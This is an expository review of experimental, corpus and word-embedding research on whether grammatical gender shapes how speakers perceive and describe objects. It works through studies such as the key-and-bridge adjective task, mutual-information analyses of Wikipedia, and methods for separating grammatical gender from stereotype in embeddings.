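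So the two groups may have differed greatly in how much they remembered but hardly at all in how much grammar influenced their guesses. The calculation assumes that people remember matching and clashing names equally well, which may be wrong. Still, both results can be explained without assuming that grammar improved anyone's memory.

Osypenko and colleagues also discuss guessing. They doubt that it was deliberate, since no participant mentioned grammar when asked afterwards how they had done the task, but they accept that this kind of experiment can't rule it out. Even if participants guessed from gender unconsciously, that would fit the weak version better than the strong one, because the noun on the screen would have given them a cue when their memory failed. Participants may also have found the nouns with the same gender in both languages easier for reasons unrelated to gender. Of these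 26 nouns, including eight neuter fillers, 23 had closely related forms in Ukrainian and Russian, while among the nouns with opposite genders only "parrot" did, and only partly.

### Keys and bridges

The most famous experiment appeared in a 2003 book chapter by Boroditsky, Schmidt and Phillips. They gave German and Spanish speakers a list of 24 object names in English and asked for the first three adjectives that came to mind for each. The word for "key" is masculine in German (*der Schlüssel*) and feminine in Spanish (*la llave*). German speakers described keys as hard, heavy and jagged, while Spanish speakers described them as golden, intricate, tiny and lovely. The word for "bridge" is feminine in German and masculine in Spanish. German speakers described bridges as beautiful, elegant and slender, while Spanish speakers described them as big, strong and sturdy.

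People outside the project know little about the experiment beyond these adjectives. White, Cunningham and Zampini (2022), in *Is That “Mr.” or “Ms.” Lemon?*, note that the chapter summarised the finding without quantitative data, and Flint and Ivanova note that the full study was never published. Readers therefore can't tell how large the difference was, or whether the quoted adjectives were typical. Every participant gave three adjectives for each of 24 objects, so someone would probably have called a key lovely even if grammatical gender had no effect.

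Mickan and colleagues (2014), in *Key is a llave is a Schlüssel*, tried twice to repeat the result and failed both times. One attempt used a word association task like the original, and the other used a primed lexical decision task, in which people see a noun and then decide as fast as they can whether a string of letters is a real word. If *llave* makes Spanish speakers think of womanly qualities, they should recognise an adjective like "lovely" a little faster after it. Mickan and colleagues concluded that the original result was either a fluke or caused by some undocumented detail of the procedure, and that any real effect is too weak to detect by this kind of priming.

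White and colleagues used the adjective task with smells, which are hard to name and easily perceived differently depending on their labels. They had 16 French speakers and 16 English speakers in Montreal sniff labelled vials of household odours and write down adjectives in English. Both groups tended to describe the smells in line with existing views of them as masculine or feminine, and grammatical gender in French made no difference. However, 16 French speakers are too few to exclude a small effect. Samuel and colleagues describe a larger study by Landor (2014), in which about 600 speakers of languages with gender supplied adjectives for objects and other people assigned a man's or a woman's voice to the adjectives. The assigned voices did not match the nouns' genders.

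Boroditsky returned to the task with new colleagues and this time published numbers. Semenuks, Philips and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Grammatical Gender on Object Description*, asked 273 speakers of French, German and Romanian for three adjectives for each of 225 English nouns. Most of the nouns were the 200 most frequent in English, so the researchers could not have picked favourable ones, even by accident. They analysed the 68 nouns for things and animals that were masculine in one of the three languages and feminine in another. They scored each adjective by comparing how often participants had used it for men and for women.

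The adjectives did lean towards the noun's gender, and the difference was statistically significant. But it was only about a twelfth of the difference between the adjectives for men and those for women. It was clear for animals and borderline for abstract nouns. For concrete objects, the category that includes keys and bridges, it was not significant. There were only twelve such nouns in the analysis, so Semenuks and colleagues could easily have missed a small effect, but the best published version of the key and bridge experiment does not show the result for which the original is famous. (Other researchers have since put the same question to collections of text and to language models.)

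The effect was absent from the first adjective people wrote and appeared only in the second and third. Samuel and colleagues suggest that participants may have described the thing as they saw it, then fallen back on gender when they ran out of ideas. That is possible, but people who were writing 675 adjectives in a foreign language and had heard nothing about grammar seem unlikely to have done this consciously. Half of them were told to imagine each noun as a person, which might have made them think of gender, but the effect was not significantly larger in that half. Perhaps people's first adjectives for a common noun are much the same, and other influences have more room to affect the later ones.

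### Ratings, reaction times and slips of the tongue

Some researchers have avoided the subject of sex. Toshi Konishi (1993) had German and Spanish speakers rate nouns for potency, a quality that both groups attributed more to "man" than to "woman". German speakers rated the key, the table and the beach, which are masculine in German and feminine in Spanish, as more potent than Spanish speakers did. Participants have no obvious reason to consult grammar when rating a table for potency, so this is one of the better replies to the strategy objection. However, Samuel and colleagues point out that the differences were very small. Konishi's participants also rated men as more negative than women, but they did not rate masculine nouns as more negative than feminine ones.

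Timed tasks also leave people less room for strategy. Samuel and colleagues describe an experiment by Bender, Beller and Klauer in which German speakers sorted words by colour, using keys that also stood for "male" and "female" in other parts of the task. People responded faster when the key matched the noun's gender, but mainly for things that artists and writers personify, such as death and beauty. The effect was weak or absent for ordinary objects. Even for personified things, it held only if the usual image agreed with the grammar. War is masculine in German and people think of it as masculine, so it showed the effect. Spring (*der Frühling*) is also masculine, but people think of it as feminine, and it did not show the effect. If grammar alone had given these nouns their connotations, spring should have shown the effect too.

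Roberto Cubelli and colleagues timed how quickly people decided whether two pictured objects belonged to the same category, such as furniture or clothing. Maciuszek, Polak and Świątkowska (2019), in *Grammatical Gender Influences Semantic Categorization and Implicit Cognition in Polish*, report that Italian and Spanish speakers were faster when the two nouns had the same gender, while English speakers were not. The effect disappeared when participants had to keep repeating "blah, blah, blah". The obvious explanation is that people were silently naming the pictures and the repetition prevented this.

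The other experiment, by Stavroula Kousta and colleagues, studied the wrong words people sometimes said when naming pictures. According to Semenuks and colleagues, Italian speakers' wrong words shared the Italian gender of the right words almost twice as often as English speakers' did. Italian–English bilinguals followed the Italian pattern when they spoke Italian and the English pattern when they spoke English. If the bilinguals thought of the objects themselves as feminine or masculine, this should have affected their mistakes in both languages, but their knowledge of a word's gender need not affect their English, where they have no use for it.

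Both results favour the weak version, in which gender belongs to the word and matters while the word is in use. The memory tests and the adjective task used by Semenuks and colleagues are harder to reconcile with that version because participants did them in English, though they may have thought of the nouns in their own language anyway. White and colleagues mention a study by Boutonnet, Athanasopoulos and Thierry in which Spanish speakers matched items in English. Their answers showed no effect of Spanish gender, but their brain activity differed when the items' genders were inconsistent. This suggests that people can retrieve a noun's gender without needing it. It does not show that they associate the object with masculine or feminine traits, since recognising whether the nouns belong to the same grammatical class would be enough to produce the difference.

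### Two genders and three

The effects seem stronger in Spanish, Italian and French, which have two genders, than in German, which has three. In a later voice experiment by Sera and colleagues (2002), cited by Samuel and colleagues, French and Spanish speakers chose voices that matched the objects' grammatical gender, but German speakers did not. Gabriella Vigliocco and colleagues (2005) showed people three words and asked which two were most alike in meaning. Italian speakers chose two animals of the same grammatical gender more often than English speakers did, but German speakers did not. The Italian effect did not appear for artefacts, or for animals when the experimenters used pictures instead of words.

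Vigliocco and colleagues proposed two explanations of how gender might affect meaning, each with different predictions. In the first, children notice that nouns for women are feminine and nouns for men are masculine, and they extend the connection to other nouns. This should be easiest in a language like Italian, where nearly all nouns for people fit the pattern and every noun is masculine or feminine. The pattern is harder to see in German, because some nouns for people, such as *Mädchen* (girl) and *Kind* (child), are neuter. German articles obscure it further, because masculine and neuter nouns sometimes take the same one, as in *dem Mann* (to the man) and *dem Kind* (to the child). This explanation also predicts a larger effect for animals, which have a sex, than for objects such as tables.

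The other explanation is based on grammatical context rather than sex. Words that appear in similar grammatical surroundings often have similar meanings, so speakers might come to feel that two nouns with the same articles and endings are alike. This should happen in any language with plenty of agreement, however many genders it has, and for objects as much as for animals.

Flint and Ivanova's own experiment is the largest direct comparison of Spanish and German among these studies. Its 432 participants were 149 Spanish speakers, 143 German speakers and 140 English speakers. Each saw, in their own language, 36 nouns that have opposite genders in Spanish and German. For each noun, they chose the better match from two adjectives, one that people associate with men and one that people associate with women. The Spanish speakers' choices followed the nouns' grammatical gender. The German speakers'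 choices leaned the same way, but not enough to be statistically significant.

The adjectives differed between the languages in ways that favoured Spanish. Flint and Ivanova took candidates from the words near "man" and "woman" in a set of word embeddings and kept the ones that raters found most masculine or most feminine. The Spanish lists included *macho* and *sensual*, while the German masculine list included the words for "high-tech", "dying" and "alone", which are much less obviously masculine. The Spanish lists also contained *masculino* and *femenino*, which mean "manly" and "womanly" but also name the two grammatical genders. At least one of them appeared in 11 of each participant's 36 choices. A Spanish speaker who agrees that *llave* ("key") is *femenina* may just be identifying the noun's grammatical gender. The Spanish adjectives also had endings that agreed with the noun, while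 the German ones were in their dictionary form.

In the experiment, speakers of all three languages tended to choose the adjective whose embedding was closer to the noun's. In Spanish, the noun's gender still predicted their choices after Flint and Ivanova accounted for this closeness, so word patterns in Spanish text did not fully explain those choices. Given the adjectives used, it is hard to say whether the remaining effect of gender came from thinking of keys as womanly or from knowing that *llave* is feminine.

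Effects have also been found in languages with three genders, so the rule that three genders mean no effect is wrong. Konishi found effects with German speakers, as did Boroditsky and Schmidt, and Polish, which has three genders in the singular, shows them too. When Haertlé asked 20 Polish and 20 French speakers to choose voices for objects, both groups followed their grammar, the French more strongly. The strategy objection applies to this voice task. The same people then chose adjectives for the objects, and by that time the study's purpose may have been obvious to them.

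Maciuszek and colleagues ran three experiments on Polish. In the first, 146 people saw sets of three nouns, two of one gender and one of the other, and crossed out the one that didn't belong. Choosing at random, they would have kept the two nouns of the same gender a third of the time. They did so 51% of the time for animals, but only 32% for objects and 31% for abstract nouns. None said afterwards that they had used gender. The second experiment timed people as they sorted nouns for objects into categories, and they were faster and more accurate when the genders were consistent. In the third, people chose voices that matched the nouns' grammatical gender for both animals and objects, whether they saw words or pictures.

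The figure for animals is uncertain because there was no comparison group. Maciuszek and colleagues chose twelve exotic hoofed animals so that no two would stand out as a pair. But people kept the matching pair 61% of the time when it was feminine and only 40% when it was masculine, so some of the feminine animals may have been more alike. A comparison group of English speakers could have settled this. Boroditsky and Schmidt had already found that English speakers who knew no Spanish or German had intuitions about which animals were masculine or feminine, and that these partly matched the genders in both languages. They found no reliable match for artefacts. People's judgments about animals may therefore match grammatical gender because of the animals' own characteristics rather than the influence of grammar.

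Maciuszek and colleagues attribute the Polish results to how much grammatical agreement the language has. Osypenko and colleagues suggest something similar about Slavic languages generally, because their past-tense verbs also agree in gender. An earlier experiment by Osypenko and colleagues suggests a simpler possibility. Ukrainian–Russian bilinguals rated how similar objects were to a male or a female cartoon character, and grammatical gender affected the ratings only when the experiment left out objects with neuter nouns. The participants' languages have three genders either way, so the number of genders in the experiment may matter more than the number in the language.

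## Whether texts describe masculine and feminine nouns differently

If German speakers think of bridges as elegant, German writers should call bridges elegant more often than Spanish writers do. A large collection of texts, called a corpus, can reveal effects too weak to show up in a laboratory, because a psychologist can ask a few hundred people for adjectives, while Wikipedia has millions of nouns with adjectives beside them. Wikipedia's writers also were not taking part in an experiment on gender.

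Grammatical agreement complicates comparisons of the adjectives used with masculine and feminine nouns. Spanish writers use *robusto* with *puente* (bridge) and *robusta* with *torre* (tower), so a simple count would make masculine and feminine nouns appear to attract different adjectives when only the endings differ. Researchers avoid this by reducing each adjective to its lemma, or dictionary form, which is *robusto* in both cases. They can then test whether a noun's gender still predicts which lemmas accompany it. Even if it does, gender may not be the reason, because feminine nouns might name different sorts of things from masculine ones.

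### How much an adjective reveals

Williams and colleagues answered the question with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. For gender G and adjective A, the formula is

MI(G; A) = Σ P(g, a) log₂ [P(g, a) / (P(g) P(a))]

where P(g, a) is the share of noun–adjective pairs that combine gender g with adjective a, P(g) is the share with that gender, P(a) is the share with that adjective, and the sum runs over every combination. If gender and adjective are unrelated, P(g, a) equals P(g) × P(a), so every logarithm is zero and so is the total. If the adjective always gave the gender away, the total would be 1 bit for two equally common genders and about 1.58 bits for three.

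They took the May 2018 Wikipedia in six languages and used software to find which adjective or verb belongs with which noun. They analysed nouns for things separately from nouns for people and animals. For things, the software found between 0.6 million noun–adjective pairs (Portuguese) and 33 million (Russian). They dropped rare adjectives because they expected most of the lemmatising software's mistakes to be among them.

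| Mutual information with gender, in bits | German | Italian | Polish | Portuguese | Russian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives, nouns for things | 0.031 | 0.050 | 0.023 | 0.040 | 0.052 | 0.066 |
| Adjectives, nouns for people and animals | 0.093 | 0.132 | 0.062 | 0.093 | 0.085 | 0.111 |
| Verbs with the noun as direct object, nouns for things | 0.029 | 0.023 | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.009 |

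To test whether these figures were due to chance, Williams and colleagues shuffled the genders among the nouns 10,000 times and recalculated. All the figures in the table were statistically significant. As a further check, they applied the same method to whether nouns were singular or plural, which should have nothing to do with gender, and found less than 0.001 bits.

The effects for nouns that name things are small. The largest, a mutual information of 0.066 for Spanish, is about what you would get if every adjective appeared 65% of the time with one gender and 35% with the other. Even this may overstate the effect of gender, because each noun tends to appear with particular adjectives (bridges are often "medieval", and apples rarely are), so any division of the nouns into two groups will produce some mutual information. The tables don't give the values for shuffled genders, so it is hard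 to say how much of the 0.066 is above chance.

The link is stronger for people and animals, as one would expect when words like "pregnant" apply to only one sex. (Williams and colleagues name Polish as an exception after adjusting for how much uncertainty there was to begin with, but that is difficult to reconcile with their own figures of 0.023 and 0.062.)

They didn't examine which adjectives produce the link, so "wooden" counts as much as "elegant". They say they don't know whether gender stereotypes are involved, or whether a noun's gender influences which words writers choose.

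German verbs never agree with a noun in gender, yet the verbs that take a noun as their object carry about as much information about its gender as its adjectives do. Leftover agreement can't explain this. Stereotypes about women and men seem unlikely to explain it either, because the choice of verb depends mostly on what the object is. For example, people cross bridges and peel apples. If verbs can predict gender because of what nouns mean, adjectives probably can too.

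### Clothes and tools

An invented example shows how meaning can produce the whole effect. Suppose a language has only two kinds of nouns, for clothing and for tools, and writers mention each kind 100 times. They use feminine nouns for 80% of the clothing mentions and masculine nouns for 80% of the tool mentions. Whatever the noun's gender, they call clothing elegant 80% of the time and tools elegant 20% of the time.

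| | Feminine nouns | Masculine nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 64 of 80 elegant | 16 of 20 elegant |
| Tools | 4 of 20 elegant | 16 of 80 elegant |
| Both | 68 of 100 elegant | 32 of 100 elegant |

Writers describe feminine nouns as elegant 68% of the time and masculine nouns 32% of the time, which is about 0.10 bits of mutual information. That is more than Williams and colleagues found in any language for nouns that name things. But gender makes no difference to how writers describe either clothing or tools. Writers call feminine nouns elegant more often only because more of them name clothes. Meaning is a confounder because it influences both gender and adjectives, which makes them look connected.

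This can happen in real languages only if the gender of nouns for things is related to their meaning. In German it is, since most nouns ending in *-ung* name actions and are feminine. "Thorough" can describe an investigation (*Untersuchung*) but not a hammer (*Hammer*, masculine), so it will appear more often with feminine nouns.

*Quantifying the Semantic Core of Gender Systems* (2019) looked for a relationship between nouns' meanings and their genders in 18 languages, including French, Spanish, Italian and Russian. An embedding trained on Spanish text would have picked up gender from the articles, so the researchers represented each noun's meaning with embeddings of its translations into English, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin and Turkish, which don't assign genders to nouns for things. They found the weighted combination of the embedding's numbers that best matched the genders of three quarters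 of the nouns, then tested it on the remaining quarter. The match was statistically significant for 55 of the 90 language pairs, after a strict correction for multiple tests.

Seventeen of the 18 languages are Indo-European, and related languages inherited many of their genders from the same ancestors, so the 55 results are not independent. Slovak, Croatian and Ukrainian showed no significant relationship with any of the five. Still, English embeddings can't reflect Spanish gender agreement, and a Spanish speaker's feelings about feminine nouns could hardly have shaped Japanese text. The relationship between gender and meaning is real in many of these languages, so the clothes and tools problem is not just theoretical.

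### Changing the gender and keeping the meaning

*The Causal Influence of Grammatical Gender on Distributional Semantics* (Stańczak, Du and colleagues, 2023) tries to separate the influence of a noun's gender on the adjectives writers use with it from the influence of its meaning. The paper starts with a graph that links the three with arrows. One arrow runs from meaning to gender, because meaning partly determines gender. Another runs from meaning to adjectives, because writers describe clothes and tools differently. The third runs from gender to adjectives and represents the neo-Whorfian hypothesis. The paper aims to find out how strong this third influence is after accounting for the other two.

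Stańczak and colleagues next represented each noun's meaning as a list of 200 numbers. They had to build this list without using the adjectives that appear with the noun, because the study tests what influences the choice of those adjectives. For one version, they lemmatised Wikipedia, deleted every adjective and trained static embeddings on the remaining text with the program word2vec. For the other, they used WordNet, a database of relations between words, which records, for instance, that a bridge is a kind of structure. Unlike word2vec, WordNet does not depend on how often writers use two words together.

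They then trained a small neural network to predict a noun's adjectives from its meaning and gender. Once it was trained, they could change the gender and leave the meaning alone. They labelled all the nouns feminine, averaged the predicted adjectives, and did the same for each other gender. In symbols,

P(a | do(G = g)) = Σₙ P(a | g, n) P(n)

where n is a noun's meaning and "do" indicates that the researcher sets the gender instead of observing it. The mutual information between gender and these predicted adjectives is the effect of gender with meaning held constant. In the invented language, labelling every noun feminine leaves 80 of 100 mentions of clothing and 20 of 100 mentions of tools elegant, or 50% overall. Labelling every noun masculine also gives 50%. The mutual information falls from 0.10 bits to zero, which is correct, since gender had no effect.

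Stańczak and colleagues applied this to German, Hebrew, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. The word2vec version used between 814 and 953 common nouns for things per language, and the WordNet version used fewer. Controlling for meaning reduced the mutual information from between 0.24 and 0.55 bits to below 0.001 bits in every language and both versions. In German, for example, it fell from 0.53 to 0.0001 bits with word2vec.

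In their abstract, they call the remaining effect insignificant, but they report in their results section that in all five languages it differed significantly from what the network produced after training on shuffled genders. In their discussion, they more accurately call the effect minuscule in absolute terms, and they count it as evidence against the hypothesis.

The drop looks larger than it should because the starting figures are about ten times those of Williams and colleagues. Stańczak and colleagues had far fewer nouns, and their data include tens of thousands of different adjectives, many of them rare. An adjective that occurs only once can appear with only one gender, so it seems to predict gender perfectly. Stańczak and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of estimating mutual information might have given lower values. With so few nouns, the starting figure would have been well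 above zero even if the genders had been assigned at random. The figure after the control is therefore more informative than the size of the drop.

### Whether the control removes too much

The near-zero result does not rule out a small effect, because there are reasons to doubt that the method could have detected one.

In the graph, a noun's meaning influences its gender, but not the reverse. The strong version of the neo-Whorfian hypothesis holds that gender does influence meaning. If that is right, gender affects the adjectives through meaning, and holding meaning constant removes the effect the researchers were looking for. Flint and Ivanova suggest that something similar may happen in texts, with grammatical gender distorting the whole space of word meanings by moving feminine nouns closer to words about women. For example, if Spanish writers thought of keys as delicate, they would mention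 them more often near verbs for breaking and nouns for jewellery. Word2vec would include this pattern in its representation of what *llave* means, and controlling for meaning would remove it.

Using WordNet partly answers this objection, because it records what kind of thing a key is, not how delicate people find it. But it measured meaning poorly in several of the languages. Stańczak and colleagues compared the similarity of two nouns' numbers with people's ratings of how similar the nouns are. The correlation for WordNet was 0.36 in German, 0.23 in Spanish, 0.10 in Hebrew and 0.09 in Polish. For word2vec, it was between 0.31 and 0.46.

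The Polish result is odd. Stańczak and colleagues point out that controlling for a measure of meaning so bad that it had no relation to gender would leave the original link intact. Polish WordNet was the worst measure, yet controlling for it left the smallest effect, less than a millionth of a bit.

One possible explanation is that 200 numbers are enough to identify a noun even if they capture little of its meaning. The network could then learn each noun's adjectives separately and ignore gender. Nothing in the data would prevent this, because each noun has only one gender. *Llave*, for example, never appears as a masculine noun. Researchers could test the explanation by adding a gender effect of known size to the text and checking whether the method detects it.

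A tiny number of bits can also correspond to a difference that a psychologist would care about. When a difference is small, mutual information is roughly proportional to its square. If writers called feminine nouns elegant 51% of the time and masculine nouns 49%, the mutual information would be 0.0003 bits. In the adjective experiment by Semenuks and colleagues, the effect of a noun's gender was about a twelfth of the difference between adjectives for men and for women. Dividing Williams and colleagues' figures for people and animals by 144, the square of 12, gives between 0.0004 and 0.0009 bits, so an effect that small would also come out below 0.001. Most of the effects that Stańczak and colleagues found are smaller still, but this calculation is too rough for the difference to mean much.

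Stańczak and colleagues found that the correlation between gender and adjectives in Wikipedia is about what one would expect from differences in meaning, so it isn't evidence that gender influences writers. A large effect of gender on adjectives also looks unlikely, at least for common nouns in an encyclopaedia. A small effect could still exist, and so could a larger one limited to certain nouns, which they leave open. They add that more colloquial texts, such as Reddit posts, might give different results.

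### The same spoon in different languages

Comparing translations of a noun is another way to hold its meaning roughly constant. The Italian word for spoon, *cucchiaio*, is masculine, for example, while the Spanish word, *cuchara*, is feminine. Onnis and Lim (2024), in *Distributed semantic representations of inanimate nouns are gender biased in gendered languages*, compared the embeddings of nouns for things with those of anchor words such as "male" and "female", in 26 languages with grammatical gender and in English. In the gendered languages, nouns were closer to the anchors that matched their grammatical gender. This was also true when they compared translations of the same noun that differed in gender. They conclude that grammatical gender introduces a gender bias into the meanings of nouns.

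That one-page abstract gives no effect sizes, but Flint and Ivanova found the same pattern and reported it in more detail. They measured how close their 36 nouns with opposite genders in Spanish and German were to "man" and "woman" in static embeddings. The nouns were closer to "man" in the language where they are masculine and closer to "woman" in the language where they are feminine. They were also closer to adjectives that people associate with the matching sex, but this effect was much smaller in German than in Spanish. In contextual embeddings from the language model BERT, the effect on adjectives held for Spanish but was mostly not significant for German.

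These results seem to contradict those of Stańczak and colleagues, since the embeddings of nouns with the same meaning differ according to gender. But embeddings trained on ordinary text also reflect grammatical agreement, so *cuchara* could be close to *mujer* (woman) just because both follow *la*.

In *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019) scored words by how far their embeddings lean towards "he" or "she". In English embeddings, "nurse" scores 0.10 towards "she". In Italian embeddings, the feminine noun *zuppa* (soup) scores 0.08 towards *lei* (she), and the masculine noun *secolo* (century) scores 0.07 towards *lui* (he). The scores for "nurse" and *zuppa* are close, although Italians presumably don't stereotype soup as female.

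### Agreement that survives in the text

If agreement explains the disagreement, the lean should mostly disappear when researchers remove agreement from the text before training the embeddings. Gonen and colleagues tested something very close to this. Across 529 pairs of nouns for things, they compared the average cosine similarity of same-gender pairs with that of different-gender pairs. In Italian, the averages were 0.442 and 0.385, a gap of 0.057. The gap for the English translations was only 0.009.

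They then changed the words around each noun so that those words no longer showed its gender, and trained new embeddings on the altered text. The Italian gap shrank to 0.013, which removed 92% of the excess over English. The German gap fell from 0.076 to 0.043, the same as the gap between the English translations, which removed all of the excess.

More than half of the original German gap also appears in English, where the nouns have no gender. German nouns of the same gender in this list therefore tend to be more alike in meaning than nouns of different genders, as the clothes and tools example requires. This tendency is much weaker in the Italian list.

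*Grammatical Gender, Neo-Whorfianism, and Word Embeddings* (Kann, 2019) had reached a similar result by a different method. Kann trained static embeddings on Wikipedia in nine languages, including French, Spanish, Italian and Russian, and used a neural network to predict from a noun's embedding whether it was masculine or feminine. With ordinary text, the network was up to 30 percentage points more accurate than a baseline that always chose the more common gender. With lemmatised text, it was not significantly better than this baseline in any language. Kann also looked for the direction in the embeddings that best separated masculine from feminine nouns. In Spanish, a noun's position along this direction correlated with its gender at 0.85 in ordinary text and 0.07 in lemmatised text.

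Kann took this result as evidence against the neo-Whorfian hypothesis. Kann's test was much less sensitive than that of Williams and colleagues, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Williams and colleagues pooled millions of noun–adjective pairs, enough to detect a very weak link. Kann used a network to predict the gender of individual nouns in a list of a few hundred, and a weak link would hardly improve its predictions.

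Some of her other figures are harder to dismiss as zero. When she lemmatised the surrounding words but left the nouns with their endings, the correlation was 0.42 in Russian and 0.33 in Slovak. She reports that none of the correlations with lemmatised surroundings was significant. This is surprising, because 0.42 would normally be significant with as few as 25 nouns. Grammar could produce such correlations without any influence from ideas about femininity. In Russian, a masculine noun for a thing has the same form as subject and object, while a feminine noun in *-a* has two different forms. The verbs and prepositions around a form can therefore reveal its gender even without agreement.

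Lemmatising doesn't always remove agreement. When Gonen and colleagues replaced the Italian words around each noun with their lemmas, they removed just 12.5% of the excess similarity. Their dictionary gave *dei* and *delle*, the masculine and feminine plural forms of "of the", different lemmas, so these very common words still revealed the gender of the next noun. Matching such pairs by hand raised the figure to 69%. *Usato* and *usata* (used) could also get different lemmas, because each is both an adjective and a verb form. Kann's software used the whole sentence and seems to have done better, since her Italian correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.03.

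Imperfect lemmatising could therefore have slightly inflated Williams and colleagues' results, except those for German verbs. It could also have affected the word2vec version of Stańczak and colleagues' study. They suspect that those embeddings retained some gender information, because the effect left after the control was consistently larger than with WordNet.

Agreement thus probably explains most of the lean that Onnis and Lim found. Repeating their comparison of the words for "spoon" on text with the agreement carefully removed would settle the matter. If *cuchara* were still closer to "female" than *cucchiaio* is, the difference would have to come from what Spanish and Italian writers say about spoons. Developers of language models don't remove agreement from their training text, so the models learn to associate soup with "she".

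## Telling grammatical gender from stereotype inside a model

Spanish speakers say *una mesa alta* (a tall table) and *una mujer alta* (a tall woman), but *un hombre alto* (a tall man). Because *mesa* and *mujer* appear with the same forms of articles and adjectives, training tends to give them similar embeddings, even if Spanish speakers don't associate tables with women.

The similarity makes stereotypes hard to measure in a Spanish model. If *enfermera* (female nurse) lies close to *mujer* (woman), the reason could be what writers say about nurses, the feminine words around both nouns, or the fact that an *enfermera* is a woman. Only the first could be evidence of a stereotype.

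### The association score

Aylin Caliskan and colleagues introduced the usual measure of a word's lean, the association score, for English embeddings. It is the word's average similarity to male words minus its average similarity to female words:

s(w, A, B) = (1/|A|) Σ cos(w, a) − (1/|B|) Σ cos(w, b)

Here w is the word's embedding, a runs over the set A of male words (such as "man", "boy" and "father"), b runs over the set B of female words, and |A| and |B| are the numbers of words in the sets. Scores range from −2 to 2, with positive scores meaning the word leans towards men and negative scores meaning it leans towards women.

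An invented example with only two numbers per embedding shows how grammar distorts the score. The first number reflects grammar and is positive for nouns that occur with masculine forms and negative for those that occur with feminine ones. The second reflects meaning and is positive for words that writers use in connection with men and negative for those they use in connection with women. *Hombre* is (0.6, 0.8) and *mujer* is (−0.6, −0.8), and each is the only word in its set. *Mesa* is feminine but has nothing to do with either sex, so it is (−1, 0). *Maquillaje* (make-up) is a masculine noun that writers mostly use in connection with women, so it is (0.8, −0.6).

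All four embeddings have length 1, so the cosine similarity is the sum of the products. *Mesa* has a similarity of −0.6 to *hombre* and 0.6 to *mujer*, so it scores −1.2. *Maquillaje* has a similarity of 0 to both, so it scores 0. Because of grammatical gender, the word for table scores as strongly female, and the score for the word for make-up doesn't reflect its connotation.

To correct this, a researcher can subtract the grammatical gender direction, the line in the embedding space along which masculine and feminine nouns differ. If d is a direction of length 1, then removing it from an embedding e leaves

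e′ = e − (e · d) d

where e · d is how far the embedding extends along d. The grammatical direction in the example is (1, 0). Removing it from *hombre* leaves (0, 0.8), and removing it from *mujer* leaves (0, −0.8). With these corrected anchor words, the scores come out as they should.

| | Embedding | Score before the correction | Score after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *mesa* (table) | (−1, 0) | −1.2 | 0 |
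| *maquillaje* (make-up) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | −1.2 |

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and none of them stands for grammar alone. Researchers have to estimate the direction for grammatical gender, usually from nouns for things. If the masculine ones also tend to have manly connotations, the estimated direction will tilt towards meaning. In a simplified embedding with one number for grammar and one for meaning, it might come out as (0.8, 0.6) instead of (1, 0).

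The tilt matters most for pairs such as *profesor* and *profesora* (a male and a female teacher), which differ in both grammar and sex. Suppose their vectors are (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). Removing the correct direction leaves (0, 0.8) and (0, −0.8), which eliminates the difference in grammar and preserves the difference in sex. Removing the tilted direction leaves about (−0.17, 0.22) and (0.17, −0.22), which preserves only 28% of the difference in sex. Sex is part of the meaning of *profesora*, so a translation program that lost this information would make more mistakes.

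### Corrections to static embeddings

The first studies of the problem used static embeddings. McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020), in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, trained embeddings on film and television subtitles in German, Spanish, Dutch and English. They compared masculine with feminine nouns for objects, choosing nouns with opposite genders in German and Spanish, such as the words for the sun and the moon. They reported an effect size, which is the difference between the average association scores of two sets of words divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. It can't exceed 2 when the two sets are of equal size.

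The effect size for grammatical gender was 1.9 in both German and Spanish, so the masculine and feminine nouns were almost completely separate. The stereotype that links careers with men and family with women had an effect size of 1.6 in English, 0.85 in German and 1.0 in Spanish, and the German and Spanish effects were not statistically significant. The objects had opposite genders in German and Spanish, so their meanings can't explain why they leaned towards men in one language and women in the other.

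Lemmatising the subtitles removed almost all of the effect of grammatical gender. But in this step McCurdy and Serbetçi also replaced "she" with "he" in the English text, and the career stereotype became weaker in English too. English nouns have no grammatical gender, so this step probably also erased some of the evidence about women and men that researchers want to measure.

Embeddings can also be corrected after training. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019) did this for Spanish and French in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, using much the same method as the example above. They derived a gender direction from pairs such as *hombre* and *mujer*, and a grammatical direction from about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns. With the grammatical direction alone, they could identify a noun's gender correctly 92% of the time in Spanish and 83% in French. The cosine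 similarity between the two directions was 0.389, compared with 0.6 in the invented example, so the directions overlapped but were far from identical. After subtracting the overlap, they found that most of the inanimate nouns they plotted, such as the words for "map" and "spoon", lay near zero on the remaining direction.

A score of zero would be wrong for *doctora*, however, because a *doctora* is a woman. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared the two forms of each occupation. If *doctora* leans as far towards women as *doctor* leans towards men, they count the pair as unbiased. The feminine forms generally leaned further. Each occupation's lean in Spanish correlated at 0.45 with its lean in English, which suggests that some ordinary stereotypes remain in Spanish after accounting for grammatical gender. "Nurse" and "mathematician" each leaned the same way in both languages, but "chef" did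 not.

Part of the imbalance may instead arise because Spanish speakers use *doctor* both for men and for doctors in general, so the masculine form also occurs in passages about women. A pair could therefore be lopsided even if nobody had any stereotypes about doctors. The imbalance affected how well the embeddings worked. Zhou and colleagues used Spanish and English embeddings in a shared space to solve analogies such as "good is to doctor as *buena* is to what?", where the feminine adjective calls for *doctora*. They scored each answer as 1 if the right word ranked first, 1/2 if it ranked second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The average was 0.69 for masculine forms and 0.21 for feminine ones. Their best correction, which moved the two forms to equal distances from the centre and also removed gender from the English words, changed the averages to 0.64 and 0.35.

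### Why one direction is not enough

A correction can bring every association score to zero and still leave most of the grammatical gender in the embeddings. Gonen and colleagues showed this with a method developed for English, which removes the direction that separates pairs such as "he" and "she". When they applied it to Italian nouns for things, every noun's position along that direction became zero, but nouns of the same gender were still more similar to each other than nouns of different genders. The gap in average similarity fell to 0.049. This removed only a sixth of the gap's excess over English, while changing the surrounding words before training removed 92%.

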